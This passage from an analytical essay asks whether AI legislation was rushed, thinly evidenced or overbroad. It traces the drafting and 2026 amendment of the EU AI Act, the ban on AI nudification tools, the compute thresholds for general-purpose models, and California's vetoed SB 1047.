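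The original proposal defined AI too broadly. Its definition covered statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods, which would have included a good deal of ordinary software. The Council narrowed the definition in 2021 to exclude "more traditional software systems", and narrowed it again in 2022. The legislators finally adopted a definition modelled on the OECD's. The best argument for a slow procedure is that it let the EU fix this defect before the law was adopted. The British Parliament took six years to soften the worst parts of the Dangerous Dogs Act after passing it.

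The list of high-risk uses also changed several times, for reasons that are less clear. In 2021 the Council of the EU added systems that control emissions and pollution, but it no longer included them among its additions in its formal negotiating position, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). It also deleted three police and border uses and added digital infrastructure and life and health insurance. It exempted providers of listed systems from the duties if the system's output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Act kept a version of this exemption, and Smuha and Yeung object that providers judge for themselves whether their system qualifies.

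### What the consultation showed

Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2022), in *Of Hypothesis and Facts*, asked whether the 2021 proposal followed from the evidence that the Commission had collected. They call the Act a laudable first step, but they held the Commission to its own Better Regulation Agenda of 2015, which promises that EU measures will be based on evidence. In its consultation on the White Paper, the Commission asked companies, public bodies, campaigners, academics and citizens 60 questions, 42 of them with preset answers, and 1,216 responded.

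The European Commission's summary, *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020), counts 1,215 contributions.

| Answer | Grozdanovski and De Cooman: share of all respondents | European Commission: share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|
| A new law is needed | over 37% | 42% |
| Existing law may have gaps | 29.19% | 33% |
| Existing law is sufficient | 2.63% | 3% |
| New duties should apply only to high-risk uses | 37.66% | 43% |
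| New duties should not stop at high-risk uses | 27.22% | 31% |
| Agree with the White Paper's definition of high risk | 21.63% | 59% |

The columns differ because the Commission left out people who skipped a question, while Grozdanovski and De Cooman counted them. Roughly one respondent in ten skipped the questions about a new law and about limiting it to high-risk uses, which is enough to explain the differences. The Commission's report also appears to contain a slip: its text has 43% in favour of the high-risk limit, but the chart beside it has the labels the other way round. Grozdanovski and De Cooman's figures agree with the text.

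Support for a new law varied widely among respondents. Among citizens, 56% saw a need for one, but only 19% of business respondents did. The share was 41% among small and medium-sized firms and 11% among large companies. Large companies were also the most likely to want any new duties confined to high-risk uses.

Grozdanovski and De Cooman examined this material and a smaller consultation. They found no basis in the answers for a single law across all sectors, for building the Act on the White Paper's definition of high risk, or for the claim that the dangers of AI rise in four steps. They asked whether "the policy cart" leads "the scientific horse", and answered that "it certainly seems so". The Commission, they thought, seemed to have consulted to validate a choice it had already made.

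The criticism of the definition is weaker than it looks. Only a minority of respondents endorsed the definition, but 63% did not answer the question. Of the 449 who did, 59% agreed and about 12% disagreed. One could fairly accuse the Commission of relying on a small group of respondents, but not of overriding them.

It is also uncertain whether respondents wanted separate laws for separate sectors. The claim depends on free-text answers, and Grozdanovski and De Cooman had no access to some 450 written submissions, so they used the Commission's summaries of them. In the smaller consultation, on an early outline of the options, most of the roughly 130 respondents preferred a risk-based approach to "blanket regulation of all AI applications". Grozdanovski and De Cooman found that about 45% of them wanted mandatory rules for high-risk systems only, and fewer than 5% saw no need for a new instrument.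 They accept that the Commission took account of the answers in its central choice, to concentrate on high-risk uses.

Their third criticism is the most serious, because no consultation could have answered it. Respondents can tell the Commission what they fear and want, but not how often recruitment software rejects people unfairly, or whether it does so more often than human recruiters. Grozdanovski and De Cooman treat the answers like evidence in a trial, but most were opinions from people who had chosen to take part. A proposal that followed the consultation exactly might have been more democratic without having better evidence behind it.

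Despite these objections, the dates support their main conclusion. Von der Leyen had promised a law about seven months before the consultation opened. Respondents could still influence what sort of law it would be, but whether to have one was largely settled.

### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's two opinions

The Commission's internal Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines impact assessments before a proposal can go ahead. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) contains both of the Board's opinions on the AI Act's assessment. The Board rejected the draft after a meeting on 16 December 2020. It found that officials had described the legal form of each option but not its content, and had not explained why they had discarded other options. It wanted firm reasons for choosing four practices to ban and proper support for the list of high-risk systems. It also asked officials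 to make better use of the consultation, including minority views, and to explain what success would look like. Grozdanovski and De Cooman later made several of the same criticisms from outside the Commission.

The officials resubmitted their work on 23 February 2021, 69 days after the meeting. This time the Board gave a positive opinion and noted "substantial changes and significant improvements", though it still could not see where the cost estimates came from.

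According to the tables attached to the opinion, officials estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 per application, with a further €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500. The tables list the benefit of "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable". That may be unavoidable, because nobody has a good way to put a price on a right. But it means the Commission could not show that the benefits exceeded the costs, although it believed they did.

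The same tables help in judging whether the law was symbolic. Officials expected each country to need between one and 25 full-time staff for supervision, and the EU itself to need five. Smuha and Yeung doubt that the Act will protect people as well as it seems to, because it leaves many critical tasks to providers. They also think Parliament's added references to democracy and the rule of law were little more than rhetoric. If they are right, these are signs of symbolism, but the EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, so there has been little chance to see their effects.

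### A slow law on thin evidence

The Commission's preparation was far more thorough than that for the Dangerous Dogs Act. The impact assessment devotes fifteen pages to the problems and compares five options, from a voluntary label to mandatory rules for all AI. But by the Commission's own standard, the evidence was weak on the two points that matter most, how often the harms occur and how large the benefits are.

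A legislature can spend six years on a law and still not know how common the harm it is meant to prevent is. With a new technology, there may be little evidence to collect. Grozdanovski and De Cooman note that EU courts accept weak evidence where the aim is prevention, as long as the authorities gather and weigh what is available.

Panic is a poor explanation for the thin evidence behind the AI Act, because moral panics fade quickly and the law took years. By April 2021, when the Commission proposed it, the anger over Cambridge Analytica was three years old. Ordinary politics is a better explanation, since the Commission wanted a single market with one set of rules and a standard for the rest of the world, and its president had promised legislation. But if slow, careful laws also rest on thin evidence, then thin evidence behind a hurried law is a weaker sign of panic than critics suppose.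 They would need to show that the evidence was thinner than usual for a law on a new technology.

### General-purpose models before ChatGPT

The 2021 proposal based its duties on a system's intended purpose, which created a problem that officials noticed within months. A language model has no particular purpose, but a customer could use one to build a tool for ranking job applicants, which the proposal classed as high-risk. The customer would then owe duties about training data and accuracy that only the firm selling the model could properly fulfil.

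The Council first proposed exempting the upstream firm. In the compromise text of 29 November 2021, a year and a day before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Slovenian presidency added an article under which selling or using a general-purpose system would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the article's explanatory recital, which lists speech recognition, question answering and translation as examples of what such systems do. Open Future, a think tank, understood the exemption to end where someone used the system in a high-risk application. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* more bluntly described all general-purpose systems as outside the Act.

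The exemption lasted less than six months. On 13 May 2022 the French presidency deleted it and proposed duties for general-purpose systems that might serve as high-risk systems. The reason given in the recital, which Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) quotes, was "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain". This resembles an argument about who is liable for a faulty component, and nothing in the passage concerns catastrophe or loss of control.

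The Council's negotiating position followed in November 2022. It would apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had held a consultation, carried out a detailed impact assessment, and set out how the requirements would apply in an implementing act (a detailed rule that national officials help to control). National ambassadors agreed the text unanimously on 18 November and sent it to ministers for approval without changes. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November, so Smuha and Yeung cannot be right that the Council took account of its popularity here.

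Industry was unhappy with the Act before the public took notice. In a statement dated the day ChatGPT was released, BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, said it was "gravely troubled" by the Act's direction. It objected that broad rules for general-purpose systems were inconsistent with a law based on risk. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, argued that a question so important to companies should be settled in the legislative process rather than later by administrators. Legislators did settle it a year later, though hardly in the way Bitkom had hoped.

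### What changed after November 2022

ChatGPT slowed the law down, which is not what one would expect if legislators were panicking. In November 2022, the European Parliament's two lead committees expected to vote on their report in the first quarter of 2023, but they did not vote until May. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes how generative AI disrupted work on the bill and forced lawmakers to reconsider who along the AI value chain should be responsible for what.

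The substance changed more than the timetable. The Council had treated a general-purpose system as a possible component of a risky one. The Parliament wanted duties for the developers of "foundation models", its term for large models that others build on, regardless of how those models were later used, and it wrote the duties into the law itself. Under its text, a developer would have had to assess a model's risks before any customer used it. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency paper, maintains that the same concerns lay behind both approaches, which plays down how much they differed.

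In the autumn, Spain held the presidency and worked towards a tiered scheme with stricter rules for more powerful models. The scheme met resistance in November. *AI Act at risk* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, says that Germany, France and Italy turned against comprehensive regulation under pressure from their domestic AI companies and proposed self-regulation through a code of conduct. *Interpreting the EU's Political Agreement on the AI Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Germany and France feared their own developers would be at a competitive disadvantage, and that the dispute threatened the whole Act. The Commission then offered a weaker compromise.

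Spain circulated a version of it on 28 November. Ambassadors were due to discuss it on 1 December, although the three governments still did not support it, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The final trilogue began on 6 December and reached a deal late on the 8th, after what Infosecurity Magazine called a record-breaking 36 hours of talks. Negotiators were in a hurry because Belgium would take over the presidency in January and Europeans would elect a new Parliament in June. If the talks had failed, the law might have had to wait until after the elections, according to The Next Web's *Inside the EU’s tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023).

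The rules for general-purpose models show signs of haste, at least from the final weeks of negotiation. The pressure came mainly from the legislative schedule, and lobbying in those weeks pushed for weaker rules as well as stronger ones.

### The 10^25 threshold

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The total roughly indicates how capable the model will be, and the developer can estimate it in advance. The negotiators used this total to separate ordinary general-purpose models from those with "systemic risk". The draft of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), differs in several ways from the Spanish text of eight days earlier.

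| Provision | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities | more than 10^26 FLOP | more than 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | creates a presumption of market impact | creates no presumption |
| Duty to evaluate the model | all general-purpose models | only models with systemic risk |
| Duty to conduct adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | none | models with systemic risk |
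| How the Commission may change the threshold | implementing act | delegated act |

The changes look like a trade. Developers of ordinary models no longer had a burdensome duty, while the strict tier gained duties and its compute threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 floating-point operations. The presidency's covering note doesn't explain the first figure, which was also the one in the US executive order of October 2023, and the December draft doesn't explain the second. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) cites a press report from 7 December that the negotiators had provisionally agreed on 10^25, the figure that went into the Act.

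Under the December draft, a model above the threshold was presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider had two weeks to notify the Commission and could argue that the model was an exception. If the Commission was not persuaded, the model stayed in the strict tier. The Commission could also put a smaller model there, for instance after an alert from a scientific panel. The provider must disprove the presumption, as a dog's owner must under the Dangerous Dogs Act, but the consequences are much milder. A provider in the strict tier must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, protect it against theft and hacking, and document its energy use.

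Very few models fell into the strict tier at first. In a statement the day after the deal, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) listed only GPT-4, potentially Gemini, and perhaps one or two others, and he thought the threshold was too high. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have left the tier empty at the start. It is hard to call the strict tier overbroad when it covered a few of the richest companies in the world. The lower tier covered many more models. According to a recital in the December draft, a model with a billion parameters, which is small for a language model, could count as general-purpose. But the lower tier's duties mostly concerned documentation and copyright, and openly released models were exempt from some of them.

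The threshold's weakness is that it is fixed, while the December draft defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises with the technology. As developers spend more on computing, more models exceed the threshold, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Better algorithms also let developers get the same capabilities from less computing, so a dangerous model might stay below it. By 2026 GPT-4 was more than three years old and far behind the leading models, and 10^25 had become a poor guide to which models were the most advanced.

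The negotiators expected advances in technology to make the threshold outdated, so the December draft gave the Commission power to amend it in the light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" and to add other benchmarks. The Commission may do so by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. A British minister can extend the list of banned dogs in much the same way. Changing the threshold under this power would not count as later repair, because the negotiators planned for it.

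No impact assessment covered the rules for general-purpose models at the time of the deal. The assessment of April 2021 was more than two years old and predated those rules. The Council's plan of November 2022 had made a detailed assessment a condition of applying the requirements, but the negotiators dropped this condition when they put the duties directly into the law. The presidency's note to the ambassadors mentions no study of what the strict tier would cost or prevent. The evidence behind the rules for general-purpose models was clearly thinner than the evidence behind those for high-risk uses.

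### Advocacy or a real gap

The drafts of the Act don't quite support either of two explanations for its rules on general-purpose systems. Weiss-Blatt attributes the rules to alarmed advocates, while their defenders reply that ChatGPT had exposed a real gap.

Slovenia's exemption shows that officials knew by November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, that the proposal didn't make clear how to treat AI systems without a specific purpose. France closed the exemption six months before the issue drew much attention outside the industry. ChatGPT then showed a wider public why the treatment of these systems mattered. It also made the original exemption look untenable, because the exemption would have left almost all responsibility for compliance with the customers of the world's best-known AI product.

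Advocates may well have influenced the French text, though the published drafts don't record who spoke to whom. If they did, there was no public alarm for them to exploit at the time. Their influence would have been ordinary lobbying, like that of BusinessEurope and Bitkom on the other side, and would not make the law panic-driven.

The gap doesn't explain the strict tier. Sharing responsibility fairly along the chain only requires developers to pass information on to their customers, and the lower tier already makes them do that. The strict tier rests on the idea that some models may be dangerous in themselves, which entered the text during 2023, the year of the open letters about extinction. A recital on systemic risk in the December draft mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The November draft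 had nothing like this among its definitions. People who worry about catastrophic AI have long had these concerns, and it is reasonable to see their influence here. For support, the recital cites what "international approaches" had identified, which means other governments' lists of worries, not studies of the risk.

Yet the same recital lists major accidents, disinformation, discrimination and cyberattacks, which worried people who had no fear of extinction. Nor did the negotiators write only for the worst case they could imagine. The text does not include the pause in training that the best-known of the open letters had demanded. The draft also requires the codes of practice for the strict tier to cover measures in proportion to both the "severity and probability" of each risk. According to Sunstein, frightened people tend to neglect probability.

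## The 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act

The EU began to amend the AI Act before most of it had taken effect. The duties on high-risk systems, the core of the original proposal, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them and relax several other rules, and an expanded version of its proposal became law in July 2026. Only a small part of the amendment corrects mistakes in the original law, which weakens the case for treating it as the later repair of a law passed in panic. The British Parliament softened the Dangerous Dogs Act in 1997 because people had seen which dogs were killed under it, whereas nobody had yet seen the high-risk duties at work when the EU amended the AI Act.

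### Eight months from proposal to law

The amendment's short title is the Digital Omnibus on AI. An omnibus is a law that changes several others at once. The Commission presented it on 19 November 2025, and Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), disagreement over the list of product safety laws tied to the Act delayed them, and they reached a deal on 7 May. The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and adopted none of the 14 further amendments that two political groups had proposed.

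The Council approved the amendment on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, "at the very last minute", as Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* puts it. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, 231 days after the proposal, about a fifth of the time the original Act took. Legislators hurried because the duties they meant to postpone would otherwise have started to apply in August, and public alarm had little to do with it.

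### What changed, and why

The explanatory recitals of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) give official reasons for each change. These are the main changes apart from a new ban.

| Change | Official reason | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, instead of August 2026 and August 2027 | Technical standards, guidance and national authorities were late | Slow implementation |
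| "Safety component" no longer covers AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes | The old definition was unclear and could make too many systems high-risk | Error in the law |
| Firms must support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not ensure a sufficient level of it | A strict duty did not suit every firm and burdened small ones | Partly error, partly economic pressure |
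| Medium-sized firms get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines | They face burdens similar to those of small firms | Economic pressure |
| AI in machinery comes under the EU's machinery law | The two laws might overlap | Partly error, partly economic pressure |

The postponement is the largest change. A company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies had not finished writing them. Several governments had also failed to set up the authorities that were to supervise companies. These problems would have existed even if no company had complained, so the delay was not only a concession to industry. But they were failures of preparation, and the duties themselves remain almost unchanged. Lawmakers arguably should not have fixed a starting date before the standards were written, but that mistake would suggest optimism about how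 fast committees work rather than panic.

The delay has a lasting effect that is not clear from its official description. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin need not meet them until its design changes significantly, and selling a single unit before then exempts every later unit of the same model. A recruitment tool launched in the extra sixteen months can therefore stay exempt for as long as its maker does not significantly change the design. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

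The new definition of a safety component is the clearest case of legislators correcting an earlier mistake. They conceded in a recital that the old wording "risks extending the high-risk classification of AI systems beyond what is justified". The new definition excludes software that only assists users or optimises performance, unless its failure would endanger someone. The old one was part of the rules for high-risk uses, which the EU had spent six years on, so slow lawmaking did not prevent this error.

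The literacy duty is harder to classify. It had applied to every provider and every organisation using AI since February 2025, so it was one of the few rules that firms had tried to follow. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the original proposal, calls it an "unspecified obligation" and would have moved it from companies to governments and the Commission. Parliament and the Council kept a weaker duty on companies. The vagueness was a defect, but the recital also stresses the cost to small firms, citing unnamed "data".

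The relief for medium-sized firms, which the EU calls small mid-caps, was economic policy, not the correction of a defect. The original Act had deliberately given concessions to small firms only, and the legislators now wanted to ease the burden on companies that had outgrown that category. The Commission presented the change as a way to make Europe more competitive and estimated that its whole proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million.

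Not every change made the law more lenient. The Commission had wanted to drop the rule that providers must register a system in a public database when, by their own assessment, it is not high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept the rule and only shortened the form. They also made the EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of most systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and gave it powers to inspect premises and impose fines. The Commission estimated that the Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, compared with the five that officials had expected in 2021.

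### The general-purpose rules survived

The legislators left the duties on general-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold unchanged. They made procedural changes to this part of the Act. For example, the Commission now publishes its assessment of the industry's codes of practice instead of approving the codes in a formal legal act.

The amendment mostly dealt with the rules for high-risk uses, which were much better prepared than the ones negotiators had settled in a rush. This weakens the charge of panic, because if alarm had produced unworkable rules anywhere in the Act, they should have been among the rushed ones.

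The evidence against the charge of panic is modest, however. The few companies in the strict tier can afford to comply, and the Commission can raise the tier's threshold without a new law. The tier's duties had also applied for only a few months when the Commission proposed the amendment, so their survival is weak evidence of their quality.

### An amendment without an impact assessment

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the omnibus. It said the changes were technical and there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Instead, it published a staff working document on costs and savings, and apart from its consultations it "mainly relied on its own internal analysis". The consultations were fairly wide. Three rounds in the spring of 2025 drew 718 responses, a call for evidence in the autumn drew 513 more, and 106 small and medium-sized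 firms answered a separate survey. But respondents mostly report problems when a survey asks about burdens, and the consultations covered the EU's digital rules in general.

The negotiations showed that lawmakers had other options. The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once standards were available, but the final law sets fixed dates. The institutions also chose differently on AI literacy and registration. An official study could have compared these alternatives, or estimated how many systems would permanently escape the duties under a delay of six, twelve or sixteen months.

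The Commission also argued that its amendments would not affect which systems the Act regulated. That may have been fair in November 2025, but the final text narrows a key definition, transfers machinery to another law and adds a ban. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, written in the final stage of the negotiations, it was too late for a proper assessment.

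Complainants told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, that the Commission had also skipped impact assessments for proposals outside AI, citing urgency. The amendment therefore shares a fault with the laws that critics call hasty. The fault is less serious in the postponement, which the EU can revise before the duties begin, than in a permanent new prohibition.

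### The ban on "nudification" systems

In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, gained the ability to edit pictures. People used it to undress women and girls in photographs without their consent. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* describes an "avalanche" of such images on X and says authorities opened investigations almost immediately under the EU's laws on online platforms and data protection. Politicians and campaigners also called for new laws.

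Parliament and the Council added a ban on sexual deepfakes to the omnibus, which was already before them. The Commission's list of measures had contained nothing on intimate images. The ban was a planned addition by April 2026 and part of the deal of 7 May, a little over four months after Grok's new feature appeared. Several people have claimed or received credit for it. La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026) credits the Spanish government, while UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, credits the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak. Her colleague Sergey Lagodinsky said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the Commission had lacked the tools to deal with the problem, "and perhaps also sufficient determination", so he wanted to ban the technology behind it.

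The new rules, which have applied since 2 December 2026, forbid anyone to sell or use AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. They also forbid systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The ban was hasty by the first of the five marks. It took four months, which is longer than Britain took over the Dangerous Dogs Act but very fast for the EU, and the Commission had closed its consultations before the scandal began. In the same omnibus, legislators postponed the high-risk duties because guidance and national authorities were not ready, yet they let the ban begin under the same conditions. When it took effect, the Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

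The evidence of harm was strong even without an impact assessment. Oliver Marsh of the digital rights campaign group AlgorithmWatch told EESC Info, an EU advisory committee's newsletter, that the exact scale was hard to estimate but clearly significant. One research group had found tens of thousands of sexualising posts by Grok within months, and another estimated that the number might be in the millions. Some of the legislators were victims themselves. Entrevue cites a study by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation that listed fifty MEPs associated with pornographic deepfakes.

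There was less evidence that Europe needed another law. Tech Policy Press points out that platforms already had to remove illegal content once they knew of it, that child abuse material was illegal throughout the EU, and that an EU directive would make producing and publishing sexual deepfakes a crime across the bloc from 2027. Those rules deal with images and the people who share them. The ban adds to them by applying to the tool before anyone has shared anything, but no official study estimated how much abuse that would prevent.

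Overbreadth was a real danger, since almost any capable image generator can produce a nude. AlgorithmWatch's policy staff, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, welcomed the plan in April but warned that it must not affect legitimate uses. The final text has several limits:

- A provider breaks the law only if it intends the system to make such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get it to do so without significant technical changes and the provider has no reasonable safeguards.
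- A user breaks the law only by using the system for that purpose, so an accidental result does not count.
- Cartoons, medical images, consensual material and edits that do not make a picture more explicit stay legal.
- Police work on child abuse cases and tests of a system's safeguards may continue where national law allows them.

These limits even exclude some of the conduct that caused the outrage. UA.News mentions fake pictures of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini. The ban probably does not cover them, because it exempts partially nude images that reveal no intimate parts. Critics quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) also object that victims must show they are identifiable, and one would rather make the creator prove consent. Under the Dangerous Dogs Act, by contrast, the owner had to disprove the charge. Legislators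 carried away by public anger would be unlikely to write so many exceptions in favour of the accused.

Whether the ban is symbolic depends on enforcement, which started poorly. On the first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to Agora Digitale Transformation. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed the authorities that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* had reported in June that many national authorities lacked the legal powers to act. An official at Luxembourg's data protection authority told the publication, "This is not a strict prohibition."

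However, the AI Office can enforce the ban against systems under its own supervision. In *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the European Commission announced requests for information to Google, Apple and Meta on the same day, using its separate powers over large platforms. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker expects the ban to at least force large companies to think harder about safeguards. That is plausible for a company like X, which has European revenue to lose, but the operator of an anonymous website hosted elsewhere has much less reason to comply.

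The ban is too recent to tell whether it will need repair. The scandal explains when the EU passed the ban and why it was in this bill, but much less of its content. The alarm was not clearly out of proportion, because the images existed in large numbers and hurt identifiable people. The ban is therefore a reactive law that shows one clear mark of panic, haste, and may show a second, symbolism.

### Overreach or retreat

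Critics had accused the EU of overreach well before it proposed the omnibus. NBC Los Angeles' *EU kicks off landmark AI law enforcement* reported in February 2025 that several technology executives and investors feared the Act might strangle innovation. Prince Constantijn of the Netherlands had complained in June 2024 that Europe's ambition "seems to be limited to being good regulators". The omnibus supports their criticism on a few points, such as the safety component and the literacy duty. It does not show that the high-risk duties were excessive, because the legislators kept nearly all of them and firms never had to comply with them.

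Others think the EU retreated too early. Marsh said that implementation of the AI Act was stalling amid a "broader deregulatory mood", and the Commission had advertised its wider digital package as a way to "save billions for businesses". The EU did back away from the high-risk duties before trying them. But companies had no standards to follow and, in some countries, no authority to consult, so a trial in August 2026 would have tested their ability to guess what the law required as much as the law itself.

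Neither complaint can yet be checked against evidence of what the duties cost and whom they protect, because the duties were delayed. The first such evidence will come after December 2027 at the earliest, and there will be less of it because systems already on sale are exempt.

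## California's SB 1047 and its veto

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so it has no record of enforcement or later correction. But legislators amended it ten times in public, their committees published long analyses of it, and Newsom gave written reasons for the veto. This material is enough to check the bill for haste, thin evidence and overbreadth.

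### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill for models larger than any then known. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) took over responsibility for the result only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation.

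The main duties were all tied to "critical harm", which had four forms:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
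- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially" enable it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere did not count. The first three forms of harm are defined fairly precisely, but the fourth would have left a good deal for the courts to interpret.

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control, and write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep the results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The bill prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It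 also required annual independent audits from 2026 and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model, to the state's attorney general. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. The penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeated violation. For a model just above the cost threshold, those limits were about $10 million and $30 million. The penalty applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions. A developer's liability for what its model did depended on whether it had taken reasonable care, and a court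 could compare its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models.

### Two hundred and four days

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The votes below come from FastDemocracy's history of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
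| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate, accepting the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |

Fortune (2024) reported the Assembly vote that day as 41 to 9, presumably from an early count. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on the 29th.

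The legislature therefore took 204 days to pass the bill after its introduction, and the governor vetoed it on day 235. Passage took four and a half times as long as the Dangerous Dogs Act took from the first Commons motion to Royal Assent, and less than a fifth of the time the EU needed for the AI Act after the Commission's proposal. This pace was normal for California. LegiPlex lists another Senate bill that left the Assembly Appropriations Committee, passed both houses, went to the governor and was vetoed on the same days as SB 1047. A second bill it lists passed the Assembly two days earlier and then followed nearly the same timetable. Two bills are a small sample, but they suggest that the legislative calendar set the pace. Wiener did not ask for the special urgency procedure, and like other bills, SB 1047 had to wait about a month after printing before legislators could act on it.

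The number of days is weak evidence of how closely legislators examined the text. According to CalMatters' *SB 1047*, the two Assembly policy committees spent 55 and 42 minutes on the bill. The full Assembly debated it for 15 minutes, six days after the last amendments, and the Senate accepted those amendments in two minutes. The House of Commons may well have spent longer debating the dogs bill, even though it gave that bill only one day. California's legislature does most of its work on a bill between hearings, through negotiations over amendments and analyses by committee staff, so those are better places to look for signs of haste.

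### Ten sets of amendments

The bill changed a great deal between its first hearing and its last vote. The March column describes the text that the Senate Judiciary Committee considered, and the June column describes the text with the amendments that the Assembly's privacy committee proposed.

| Provision | March | June | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same as June |
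| What the developer must show | That it can "reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities, or else take precautions | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" |
| New state body | Frontier Model Division | The same division, under a five-member board | Nine-member board and no division |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | Perjury | No mention of perjury |
| Independent audits | Optional | Compulsory from 2028 | Compulsory from 2026 |
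| Duty to publish prices and charge customers equally | Yes | Yes | No |

The "similar performance" test was the vaguest part of the early bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee complained in its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), that the definition lacked clarity, and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. By June, Wiener had replaced the test with the $100 million threshold, so smaller companies could be certain that the bill did not apply to them.

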